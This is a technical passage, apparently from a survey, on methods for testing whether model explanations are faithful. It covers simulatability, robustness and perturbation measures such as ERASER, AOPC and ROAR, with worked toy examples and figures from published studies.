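An explanation can improve an observer's predictions without describing the particular model that gave it. *A Positive Case* tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. In each of five model families, the normalised gain fell slightly, from 30–36% with the model's own explanations to 28–33% with the replacements. *A Positive Case* takes the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when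 the explanation came from a model with no access to the one being predicted, so the simulators were probably learning, in large part, how capable models tend to judge such cases.

The passage questions gave a similar result. Hong and Roth report that reasoning written by Meta's Llama 3 8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, and predictions of two other models' answers by 18 points on average. If a faithful explanation has to represent how one particular model reached its output, its advantage over another model's explanation is closer to a measure of faithfulness than the whole gain is. Neither figure measures the test's diagnosticity, which is how often the test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one.

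### No gain on unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which tests behaviour that is harder to anticipate. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a model to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

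The simulator reads the original conversation and predicts whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. The "no" cases are difficult because the investigator considered each edit promising enough to test. Karvonen and colleagues compared simulators given only the conversation with simulators also given the model's own explanation of its behaviour.

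Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from two models, Qwen3 8B and the far larger Qwen3.5 397B, using five simulators that ranged from Gemma 3 12B to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve the simulators' predictions. The researchers then trained both models on explanations from the pipeline. The new explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones' predictions worse, because the explanations often made confident but wrong claims about which specific edits would change the behaviour.

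Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that turn a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into descriptions for a simulator to read. None of them improved the simulator's predictions either. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them, which a simulator needs to predict what an edit will do. For one tool, the connection was explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

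Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of the self-knowledge that *A Positive Case* reports. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The experiment tested predictions rather than written explanations, so it does not directly contradict the result from swapping explanations. It does make a general capacity for self-knowledge less likely.

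### What could account for the conflict

The four 2026 studies differ in several ways at once.

| Task | Altered inputs | Effect of the model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about records and dilemmas | Similar cases from the same dataset | Accuracy rises by 4 to 11 points |
| Yes-or-no knowledge questions | Edited versions of the question | Accuracy rises by about 30 points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one |
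| Questions about a passage | Another question about the same passage | Exact matches rise by 18 to 24 points with chain of thought, and by 3 to 4 with explanations written after the answer |
| Unexpected behaviour in conversations | Edits that test a suspected cause | No gain |

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the conflict between the two studies, because both tested Qwen3 8B. Its explanations raised observers' accuracy by 8 points on records and dilemmas in one study, but gave no uplift on unexpected behaviour in the other. Karvonen and colleagues did switch off Qwen3 8B's separate reasoning mode, but the Gemma 3 models have no such mode and their explanations still produced gains in *A Positive Case*.

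Simulator strength affects the size of the gain. In *A Positive Case*, the three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 points, while the two stronger ones gained about 5 because they were already more accurate without explanations. Hong and Roth found a similar difference on yes-or-no questions, but their simulators could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from answering more often. Simulator strength can't explain why ordinary explanations didn't help in CHIVE, because even the weaker simulators there gained nothing, while the strongest simulator in *A Positive Case* gained 4.8 points.

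The altered inputs are a more likely cause. In *A Positive Case*, the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as the altered records differed from the original in more features. The kind of change also matters. On the yes-or-no questions, replacing a key term with a related word usually produced the largest gain for the weaker simulator, while replacing a quantifier, such as "all" with "some", produced some of the largest gains for the stronger one. One heart-disease record lists only nine facts about the patient, so a short explanation can cover most of what could change. A conversation can be edited in many more ways, and Karvonen and colleagues note that an explanation often won't address the edit the simulator has to judge.

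Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the tasks, and *A Positive Case* contains some evidence for this. When it repeated its test on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, the normalised gain was 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. The BBQ test also differed in using a language model to create the altered questions, which may have contributed to the drop. The low gain on Moral Machines is harder to attribute to artificial edits, because those altered scenarios came from the dataset.

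The simulators also had different amounts of information before an explanation was added. In *A Positive Case*, the simulator is given the original case and the model's decision. In CHIVE, it is given the model's full response, which may already contain much of what an explanation would add.

The difference in results therefore seems more likely to come from the tasks and the altered inputs than from the simulators, but none of the studies compares decisions about records with open conversations while keeping the simulators and the type of edit the same. The positive result is good evidence that explanations help predict decisions on similar, well-structured cases, but it provides little evidence about whether they would help someone work out why a chatbot did something strange.

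The type of explanation that helps most also varies between studies. For the Qwen 3 models in *A Positive Case*, short explanations written for the user were more useful than the raw chain of thought, which was over five times as long. On the yes-or-no questions, the two types were almost equally useful. On the passage questions, as the table shows, chain of thought was far better than explanations written after the answer. A developer could therefore find a simulatability test to support the claim that chain of thought is more faithful than the other type of explanation, or the claim that it is less faithful.

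### Predicting from the highest-scoring features

Hong and Roth also used the passage questions to test importance scores, which they turned into sentences, such as one stating which part of the passage the model mainly relied on. Naming the highest-scoring sentence improved exact matches by 10 to 17 points, while naming the highest-scoring word changed them by about one point at most, in either direction. A single word may give a simulator too little to work with, even if the score is right.

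Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid this problem by testing importance scores without putting them into words. Their method, AXE, is for models that make two-way decisions from tables of data. It tests whether the highest-scoring features are enough to recover the model's output:

1. For one case, take the *n* features with the largest scores, ignoring their signs.
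2. Using only those features, find the *k* most similar cases in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every case, using the top features from that case's own explanation, and report the share of correct predictions.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that has two features, X₁ and X₂, and outputs 1 whenever X₁ is above zero. The data form four clusters, around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). If an explanation of the output at (2, 2) ranks X₁ highest, the nearest cases by X₁ come from the two clusters on the right, where the output is always 1, so AXE recovers the output and the score is close to 1. If the explanation ranks X₂ highest instead, the neighbours come from the two upper clusters, which have opposite outputs, and the score is about 0.5.

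AXE follows three principles: an explanation's score should depend on the case it explains, should depend on the model it explains, and should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. AXE only compares cases already in the dataset, so it never has to run the model on an out-of-distribution input.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that make decisions based only on sex or race. An adversary had designed these models so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless feature instead. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, AXE always scored explanations that named the true feature above those that named a false one. A measure that alters the highest-scoring features and records the change in output failed to do so in three of the ten. Another, which alters the lowest-scoring features, failed in seven.

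The true explanations scored at least 0.95, but the false ones scored between 0.68 and 0.77. AXE reports accuracy rather than gain in accuracy, so an irrelevant feature can score well above 0.5 if the model gives most cases the same output. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing explanations of the same model than as absolute measures.

AXE can also give a high score to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose that "great" and "film" appear only together in a dataset of reviews. Both words then select the same neighbours, so AXE gives them the same score, even though the invented classifier ignores "film". Deleting one word and keeping the other would distinguish them, but the principle that excludes unrealistic inputs rules this out, because no review in the dataset contains just one of the two words.

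## Should similar inputs receive similar explanations?

Robustness tests compare explanations with each other instead of using them to predict outputs. The tester makes a small change to the input, explains the model's output again, and measures how much the explanation changed. This requires no simulator or known correct answer, but it tests faithfulness only if similar outputs on similar inputs come from similar reasoning.

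### Two versions of the test

The earliest version sets a condition only on the inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation which is valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it. A person could then use the explanation in place of the model for nearby inputs. To measure robustness, they searched the neighbours *y* of an input *x* for the largest value of this ratio:

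‖φ(*x*) − φ(*y*)‖ / ‖*x* − *y*‖

The ratio is the distance between the two sets of importance scores divided by the distance between the two inputs. No particular value counts as a pass, so the ratio is useful only for comparing methods.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network. Gradient methods were generally more stable, but not always. A barely visible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff lowered the model's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but made the gradient map look very different.

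Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the denominator. Their measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation within a distance *r* of the input:

SENS_max(φ, *x*, *r*) = max ‖φ(*y*) − φ(*x*)‖, over all *y* with ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

A tester can estimate it by sampling random neighbours. It stays finite if the scores are bounded, whereas the ratio can grow without limit if the scores jump between two nearly identical inputs.

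Neither formula includes the model's output. If a tiny edit makes the model change its answer, a faithful explanation may well have to change too, and it would then score worse under both formulas. The later version of the test therefore considers only edits that leave the output similar. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola intended this condition, although their formula omits it. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, applied it by searching for the small change to the input that alters the explanation most while the predicted label stays the same.

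Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and explained each classification with the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which all score the pixels. Even random noise that shifted each pixel's value slightly up or down changed the scores substantially. At one noise level, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes found by searching for ways to alter the explanation had a far larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, one such change moved the highest scores to a cloud above the truck without changing the network's label. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

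### An accurate explanation that has to change

The invented classifier ignores the word "like". Changing "Truly great film, I love it" to "Truly great film, I like it" leaves the score at 0.95, so the edit meets the stricter condition, but the importance scores still change.

| Word | Leave-one-out, with "love" | Leave-one-out, with "like" | Shapley, with "love" | Shapley, with "like" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
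| "truly" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| "great" | 0 | 0.45 | 0.175 | 0.375 |
| "love" or "like" | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0 |

Without "love", "great" is the only word of praise, and deleting it lowers the model's score from 0.95 to 0.50. The correct leave-one-out score for "great" therefore rises from 0 to 0.45.

The distance between the two sets of leave-one-out scores is 0.45, and between the two sets of Shapley values it is about 0.27. A method that returned the same numbers for every sentence would have a distance of 0, the best possible result. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in max-sensitivity, which is lowest for a constant explanation that ignores the input.

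Some accurate explanations of this classifier can stay the same after the edit. "The review contains praise, and 'truly' strengthens it" is correct for both sentences because it describes the rule rather than the effect of deleting one word. Whether an edit should change an explanation depends on what the explanation describes, which a distance between two sets of scores doesn't measure.

*ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the first question is whether the second feature is above 3. Two inputs that differ only in this feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the model may use entirely different features. Even if both branches end in the same output, a correct explanation should report this difference.

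Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the gradient maps before and after their attacks to the network, whose gradients change sharply over short distances. The new map is correct for the altered input, and they don't claim that the attacks show the explanation methods to be broken.

### The same label from different words

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, tested whether a model can reach the same label in different ways on similar sentences. They trained a model with two parts. The first selects some of the words, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. If the selected words change, the second part must be using different information. This design avoided relying on importance scores, whose reliability was the point in dispute.

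For film reviews, the first part selected about 20% of the words, and the model was 85.6% accurate. Ju and colleagues then ran a program that replaced words with close synonyms, searching for versions that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. They treated a word and its synonym as the same word, so a replacement alone did not count as a change in the selection.

When the program could replace 10% of the words, it found a version that shared no selected words with the original for 31.8% of the reviews. When it could replace 20%, it found one for 50.5%. In these cases, a faithful explanation of the second part would have to name different words, so it would score lower on a robustness test.

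These percentages come from the worst cases a search could find, so they don't measure how often ordinary rewording has this effect. The model also selected few words per review, which makes it easier for the selection to change completely. The selections before and after the edits overlapped more on a task about whether one sentence implies another, where the model selected 40% of the words. The experiment still refutes the claim that similar inputs with the same label must involve similar reasoning. Ju and colleagues point out that requiring the same label is a weak condition, because with two possible labels, a model that reasoned at random would repeat its prediction half the time.

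They suggest testing explanations on models trained to resist such attacks and leaving out predictions made with low confidence. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) provide some theoretical support for the first suggestion by showing that explanations tend to be more stable when the model's output varies smoothly around the input. Instability is therefore stronger evidence against an explanation method when the model is known to be smooth, because otherwise the model itself could be the cause.

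### What counts as a small change to a text

A tester can change a pixel by an amount too small to see, but can't change a word that slightly. Lyu and colleagues describe two substitutes, each with a problem. Replacing a word with a synonym keeps the meaning similar for a person, but the model's internal representations of the two words may be far apart. Adding a little noise to a word's representation changes it only slightly, but the result may not correspond to any word and may be out of distribution.

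For the invented classifier, replacing "film" with "movie" changes none of the leave-one-out scores, but replacing "love" with "like" changes which word has the highest score, even though both edits substitute a word of similar meaning. To know in advance which edit is small for the classifier, the tester would need to know which words it uses, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal.

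Free-text explanations are also difficult to test because a language model may explain the same answer differently each time it runs. A tester would first have to measure this variation and then check whether editing the input increases it. They would also have to compare what the explanations mean, since differently worded explanations can make the same claim.

### Why a user might still want stability

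Defenders of robustness can reply that an unstable explanation is hard to use, even if it is accurate. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a clinician whose model classifies a pathology image as malignant and highlights one region. The clinician might take a biopsy there or look for similar features in other patients. If the model gives the same diagnosis for a visually identical image but the explanation highlights a different region, the clinician has no good basis for doing either. Someone could also tamper with an image to redirect the clinician's attention, and the clinician couldn't detect this from the diagnosis because it would stay the same.

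This is a good reason to measure stability, but it doesn't make stability a measure of faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues advise against using robustness to evaluate faithfulness, though they think robustness may be necessary for an explanation to be understandable. *ExSum* also treats robustness as part of understandability, because people find it harder to see general patterns in erratic behaviour. In the clinician's case, the two maps may correctly show that the model relies on different regions of nearly identical images. A steadier map would be easier to act on, but it could hide a reason not to trust the model.

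Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see everything that influenced the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to learn about the disease as well as the model needs to see the features the model uses consistently across similar cases. For that purpose, they suggest the explanation may even need to be more stable than the model.

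Explanations can become more stable without becoming less accurate. Yeh and colleagues measured accuracy with "infidelity", the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores when an input is altered and the actual change. On handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On a set of photographs, though, the method with the lowest infidelity, 0.04, also had the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. Yeh and colleagues had designed that method to minimise infidelity, so its low infidelity was expected, but its high sensitivity shows that neither measure can replace the other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies the real conflict as one between accuracy at a single input and accuracy averaged over its neighbourhood.

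### Explanations that should change

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, make the opposite demand. They look for a small edit that changes the model's label, and require the explanation to change too. For example, if "Truly great film, I like it" becomes "Truly superb film, I like it", the invented classifier's score falls from 0.95 to 0.50 because it ignores "superb", and the review no longer counts as positive. The leave-one-out scores for "great" (0.45) and "truly" (0.15) both fall to zero, so the explanation changes as the test requires.

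Manna and Sett rank the words by importance before and after the edit and calculate

*d* = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is the correlation between the two rankings. If the rankings are identical, *d* is 0. If one is the reverse of the other, *d* is 1. A method's adversarial sensitivity is its average *d* over many pairs of sentences, and higher is better.

They tested six explanation methods on two language models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, using film reviews, news articles and tweets. One attack replaced words with synonyms, another altered characters within words, and a third changed details such as names, places and numbers. They kept only edits after which the model was at least 70% confident in its new label. The table gives the results for BERT on film reviews. "× Input" means the method multiplies its scores by the input.

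| Explanation method | Synonyms | Altered characters | Names, places and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The third attack rarely succeeded, so the last column is based on few examples. The plain gradient had the lowest adversarial sensitivity for both models and all three datasets, although it did moderately well on tests that remove words. Manna and Sett present their measure as a necessary condition for faithfulness, mainly useful for rejecting unfaithful methods.

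A high value is harder to interpret. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0 and therefore a *d* of about 0.5, so a method that returned random scores would easily beat the plain gradient. Integrated Gradients stayed between 0.50 and 0.58 in every test, close to what random scores would produce.

Values well above 0.5 mean that the ranking partly reversed. The change of label alone could cause this. If a method scores words by their support for the predicted label, a word that counted for "positive" will count against "negative", so the order may reverse even if the model treats the word as before. Consistent with this explanation, every method except the plain gradient had lower sensitivity on news articles, which have more than two possible labels. The synonym attack may also favour LIME and SHAP, because it first targets the words whose removal affects the output most, and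 these two methods also work by altering the input.

A model can apply the same rule to two similar inputs and still give them different labels, although Manna and Sett assume that its reasoning must differ in such cases. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the gradient of a linear model, *w*·*x*, is *w* at every input. This gradient correctly describes how the output responds to each feature, whether or not an edit changes the label. Because it is the same everywhere, it would get the best possible result for max-sensitivity and the worst possible result for adversarial sensitivity.

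## Does the output change when the cited parts of the input are removed?

Perturbation-based tests compare an explanation with the model's output, not with another explanation. If the explanation is faithful, removing the parts of the input it ranks highest should lower the output a lot, and removing those it ranks lowest should lower it only a little. The edits can be much larger than in a robustness test, so the altered input may look nothing like the original.

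### Keeping the rationale or deleting it

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for rationales in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full input *x*, and let *R* be the rationale:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the words in *R*)

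comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the words in *R*)

Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the rationale is left, so lower is better. (The name is confusing, because a rationale that is fully sufficient has a sufficiency of 0.) Comprehensiveness is the fall when the rationale is missing, so higher is better. For the invented classifier and "Truly great film, I love it", the results are:

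| Rationale | Score with only these words | Sufficiency | Score without these words | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0 |
| "truly" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "great" and "love" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| "truly" and "great" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

"Great" scores better than "truly" on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The measures disagree because the sentence also contains "love", which is in neither rationale, and while "love" is present, deleting "great" doesn't change the output. Replacing "love" with "like", which the classifier ignores, raises the comprehensiveness of "great" to 0.45 and leaves its sufficiency at 0.15. The scores for "truly" don't change, so "great" is then better on both measures.

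The length of the rationale also affects the scores. A rationale that includes the whole sentence gets the best possible results, a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.45, but doesn't show the reader which words mattered. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of similar length. However, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) point out in *F-Fidelity* that it is unclear what fraction of an input the tester should remove.

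### Removing words one after another

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids choosing a length. The tester removes the parts in a given order until none is left, and averages the fall in the score over all *N* steps:

AOPC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the first *i* parts)]

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses the names from *ERASER* for the averaged versions too. It calls the AOPC comprehensiveness when the tester removes the highest-scoring parts first, and sufficiency when the tester removes the lowest-scoring parts first.

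Suppose one explanation ranks the example's words in the order "great", "love", "truly", and another ranks them "truly", "great", "love". Both put the three irrelevant words last.

| Words removed so far | Fall with "great" ranked first | Fall with "truly" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | 0.45 each time | 0.45 each time |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.35 |

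The ranking that starts with "great" now has the better comprehensiveness, because its second step leaves neither word of praise in the input. "Truly" did better when the tester removed only one word.

### Predicting the size of the fall

AOPC uses only the order of the scores. Infidelity, the measure by Yeh and colleagues that the previous section described in words, also uses their sizes. Shanklin and colleagues write it as

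infidelity = E[(φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²]

where *I* is a random change to the input, φ·*I* is the fall that the importance scores predict, and E is the average over many such changes. If the change deletes words, φ·*I* is simply the sum of the deleted words' scores. Lower infidelity is better.

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, compares the same two quantities. *DeepFaith* (2025) expresses it as a correlation across subsets *S* of the input parts:

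faithfulness correlation = corr(Σ of φᵢ over *i* in *S*, *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *S*))

A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and actual drops in output increase and decrease together exactly. Multiplying every importance score by ten changes the infidelity but not the correlation.

Both measures depend on which deletions the tester tries. The table uses the leave-one-out scores and Shapley values for the example sentence. In one column, the tester deletes "truly", "great" or "love" alone, and in the other, each of the seven possible groups of these words, including the single words.

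| Measure and scores | Single words | All seven groups |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, leave-one-out | 0 | 0.042 |
| Infidelity, Shapley | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Correlation, leave-one-out | 1 | 0.21 |
| Correlation, Shapley | −1 | 0.82 |

Leave-one-out scores are perfect for single deletions because that is what they measure. They do badly on groups because they predict no fall when "great" and "love" are both deleted, but the actual fall is 0.45. Shapley values have the worst possible correlation for single deletions and a good one for groups. Both columns use the same classifier and the same scores.

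Published versions of these measures vary in the same way. A catalogue of metrics by DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes some that set features to zero one at a time or in small groups, some that alter subsets of a fixed size, and some that add random changes to every feature.

### Parts that interact

All of these measures work best if each part of the input contributes independently to the output. Edin and colleagues give a small example of the problem with a related test, sensitivity-*n*, which requires the scores of the removed features to sum to the change in output. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so each score must be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so the scores must sum to 1. No pair of scores meets both requirements, so any explanation that gives each feature a single score would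 fail the test.

The usual remedy is to remove parts in groups, as AOPC does. But the number of possible groups doubles with each added word, so for long texts a tester can try only a small sample. If the tester deletes 10 words at random from a 100-word review, the chance of deleting both "great" and "love" is under 1%. AOPC does better because it follows the explanation's ranking, so it removes the two words together if both are ranked at the top.

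Redundancy still creates a conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency under AOPC. In the example sentence, a ranking must put both words of praise first to get the best possible comprehensiveness (0.375), but it must put "truly" between them, in second place, to get the best possible sufficiency (0.10). No ranking does both, so even a perfect method would miss the best score on at least one measure.

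### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing part of an input may change a model's output because the input is now damaged, even if the model didn't rely on that part. Lyu and colleagues consider this problem more serious for text than for images, since removing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless, while removing one pixel hardly alters a picture. Zheng and colleagues report that standard removal tests sometimes rate random explanations above ones that match the known answer.

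A developer could also exploit the problem, because a model can behave differently on cut-up text than on whole sentences. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added an algorithm to existing models to game the *ERASER* measures. On one dataset, the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen rationales rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

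Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, an image-classification network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, so much of the original network's drop in accuracy probably came from the unfamiliar appearance of the pictures.

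Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), therefore trains a new model before measuring the effect of a removal:

1. Compute importance scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set, and repeat the training five times to average out chance.

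A larger fall in accuracy counts as evidence of better importance scores. Hooker and colleagues first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information. They ranked those four last, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had removed all 12 useless features.

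On three large image collections, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine scores from several noisy copies of an image, clearly did better than the random ranking.

### What retraining changes

One objection to ROAR is that it evaluates explanations of one model by testing another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been either unimportant or redundant. Testing several levels of removal can reveal redundancy, because accuracy falls sharply once every copy of the information has been removed.

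A retrained model can also use information that the original never used. The invented classifier ignores "superb", but if a tester deletes "great" and "love" from every review and trains a new classifier, the new one may learn to recognise "superb" and remain accurate. An explanation that named "great" and "love" would then do poorly on ROAR, even though the original classifier can't reach a positive score without one of them.

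Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute part of the poor results under ROAR to negative scores. In a picture of a kite, some of the kite's pixels may count as stronger evidence for another class and so receive negative scores. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so these pixels remain and the new network learns to recognise kites from them. Integrated Gradients had done worse than random removal under ROAR. When Cai and colleagues ranked its scores by size and ignored the signs, it did better, and removing 90% of the pixels left accuracy 6% below the level for random removal. Hooker and colleagues had found a smaller effect when they squared the scores before ranking, which also discards the signs and made the three basic methods slightly better than random.

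The shape of the removed area also affects the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph, neither of which used a model. The retrained network was 71% accurate after removing scattered pixels and 28% after removing one random rectangle. They then blurred the maps from several explanation methods and some simple baselines. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 74 or 76 of 81 comparisons, depending on the type of blur. It did slightly better still on ROAD, a variant intended to reduce such distortions.

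This also casts some doubt on the original winners, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Part of their advantage may have come from the shape of the area they removed. In 2022, Rong and colleagues identified a related problem, that the pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class. If an explanation method always cuts out a bird-shaped area, a new network can learn to recognise the outline.

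### Familiarising the model with gaps

Several later fixes try to prepare a model for inputs with missing parts without training a new model for each explanation method. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model, training it a little further on inputs with random parts removed. They don't use any explanation to choose those parts, so the pattern of gaps can't reveal the input's class, and the same copy can be used to test every method. When they test an explanation, they remove only a random portion of the parts it ranks highest, and never more than the most they removed during fine-tuning.

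For example, suppose the copy was trained on inputs with up to 10% of their words missing, and an explanation names 40 words in a 100-word review. A tester who wanted to remove 20 of those words could remove only 10. Such limits keep the input similar to the training data but make redundancy harder to find. If the limit for the example sentence is one word, removing either "great" or "love" from the rationale will never lower the classifier's score, because the other word remains.

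Cai and colleagues keep the top-ranked features and remove the rest, then fine-tune only the network's final layer. The earlier layers, which extract the information, don't change, so the tested model stays closer to the one the explanation describes. Using a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, they ran this test about 100 times as fast as full retraining. But keeping the top-ranked features may be a less demanding test than removing them. Hooker and colleagues tried keeping them with full retraining and found that the results barely differed between explanation methods.

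Developers can also prepare a model for this test by training it on masked text, in which a blank marker replaces some words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts masking as a valid intervention if the model was trained this way. A tester can then examine the deployed model itself. This doesn't help with a model already trained on complete sentences, unless its developers are willing to change it.

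Other researchers leave the model alone and change how the input is edited. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that earlier tests mostly deleted words or replaced them with fixed values, and argues for keeping altered inputs within the training distribution. In 2022, Yin and colleagues tried making small changes to a word's internal representation, reasoning that the model should be more sensitive to changes in important words. Lyu and colleagues object that a change of the same size may be ordinary for one word and strange for another, depending on how many other words have similar representations. They conclude that there is no perfect fix for text yet.

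### Leave-one-out as the hidden standard

Even if every altered input were familiar, the test would still favour one type of explanation. If a rationale can contain only one word, its comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score, so no other method can score higher than one that picks the word with the highest leave-one-out score. Lyu and colleagues credit Ju and colleagues with showing that AOPC also reduces to leave-one-out when the tester limits the number of features. They call this the family's most fundamental assumption, because the test uses one explanation method as the ground truth and scores the others by how closely they match it.

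Removing larger groups weakens the link with leave-one-out, but the best explanation is then whichever ranking makes the output fall fastest. A search can find that ranking directly. Cai and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Wang and Wang that such a search optimises the removal process and departs from the purpose of describing the model's behaviour.

A better defence is to state what an explanation claims before choosing the test. According to Shanklin and colleagues, each of these measures checks whether the model's behaviour fits a claim that the tester attributes to the explanation. If a developer offers leave-one-out scores as a statement of what deleting each word would do, deleting the words is the right check and isn't circular. But Shapley values average a word's effect over many groups of words, so single deletions don't test them. This defence removes the circularity, but a high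 mark then supports only the claim tested and can't show that one method is more faithful than another in general.

### Scores from different models

Researchers also use these measures to compare models, for instance to show that a new training method makes a model's explanations more faithful. Edin and colleagues show why raw scores can't support such comparisons, using two models simple enough to explain exactly. Each model adds up four weighted features, with weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When all four features are present, the correct importance scores are the weights. Yet these scores have a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, only because the second relies mainly on one feature.

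Interactions can widen the gap. For example, one model might follow the rule 0.7(*x*₁ or *x*₂) + 0.3(*x*₃ or *x*₄), and another the same rule with "and" in place of "or". The best ranking for the "or" model has a comprehensiveness of 0.60, while the worst ranking for the "and" model has 0.65. Someone comparing the raw scores would therefore prefer the worst explanation of the "and" model to the best explanation of the "or" model.

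Normalised AOPC places each score between the lowest and highest values that any removal order could produce for the same model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

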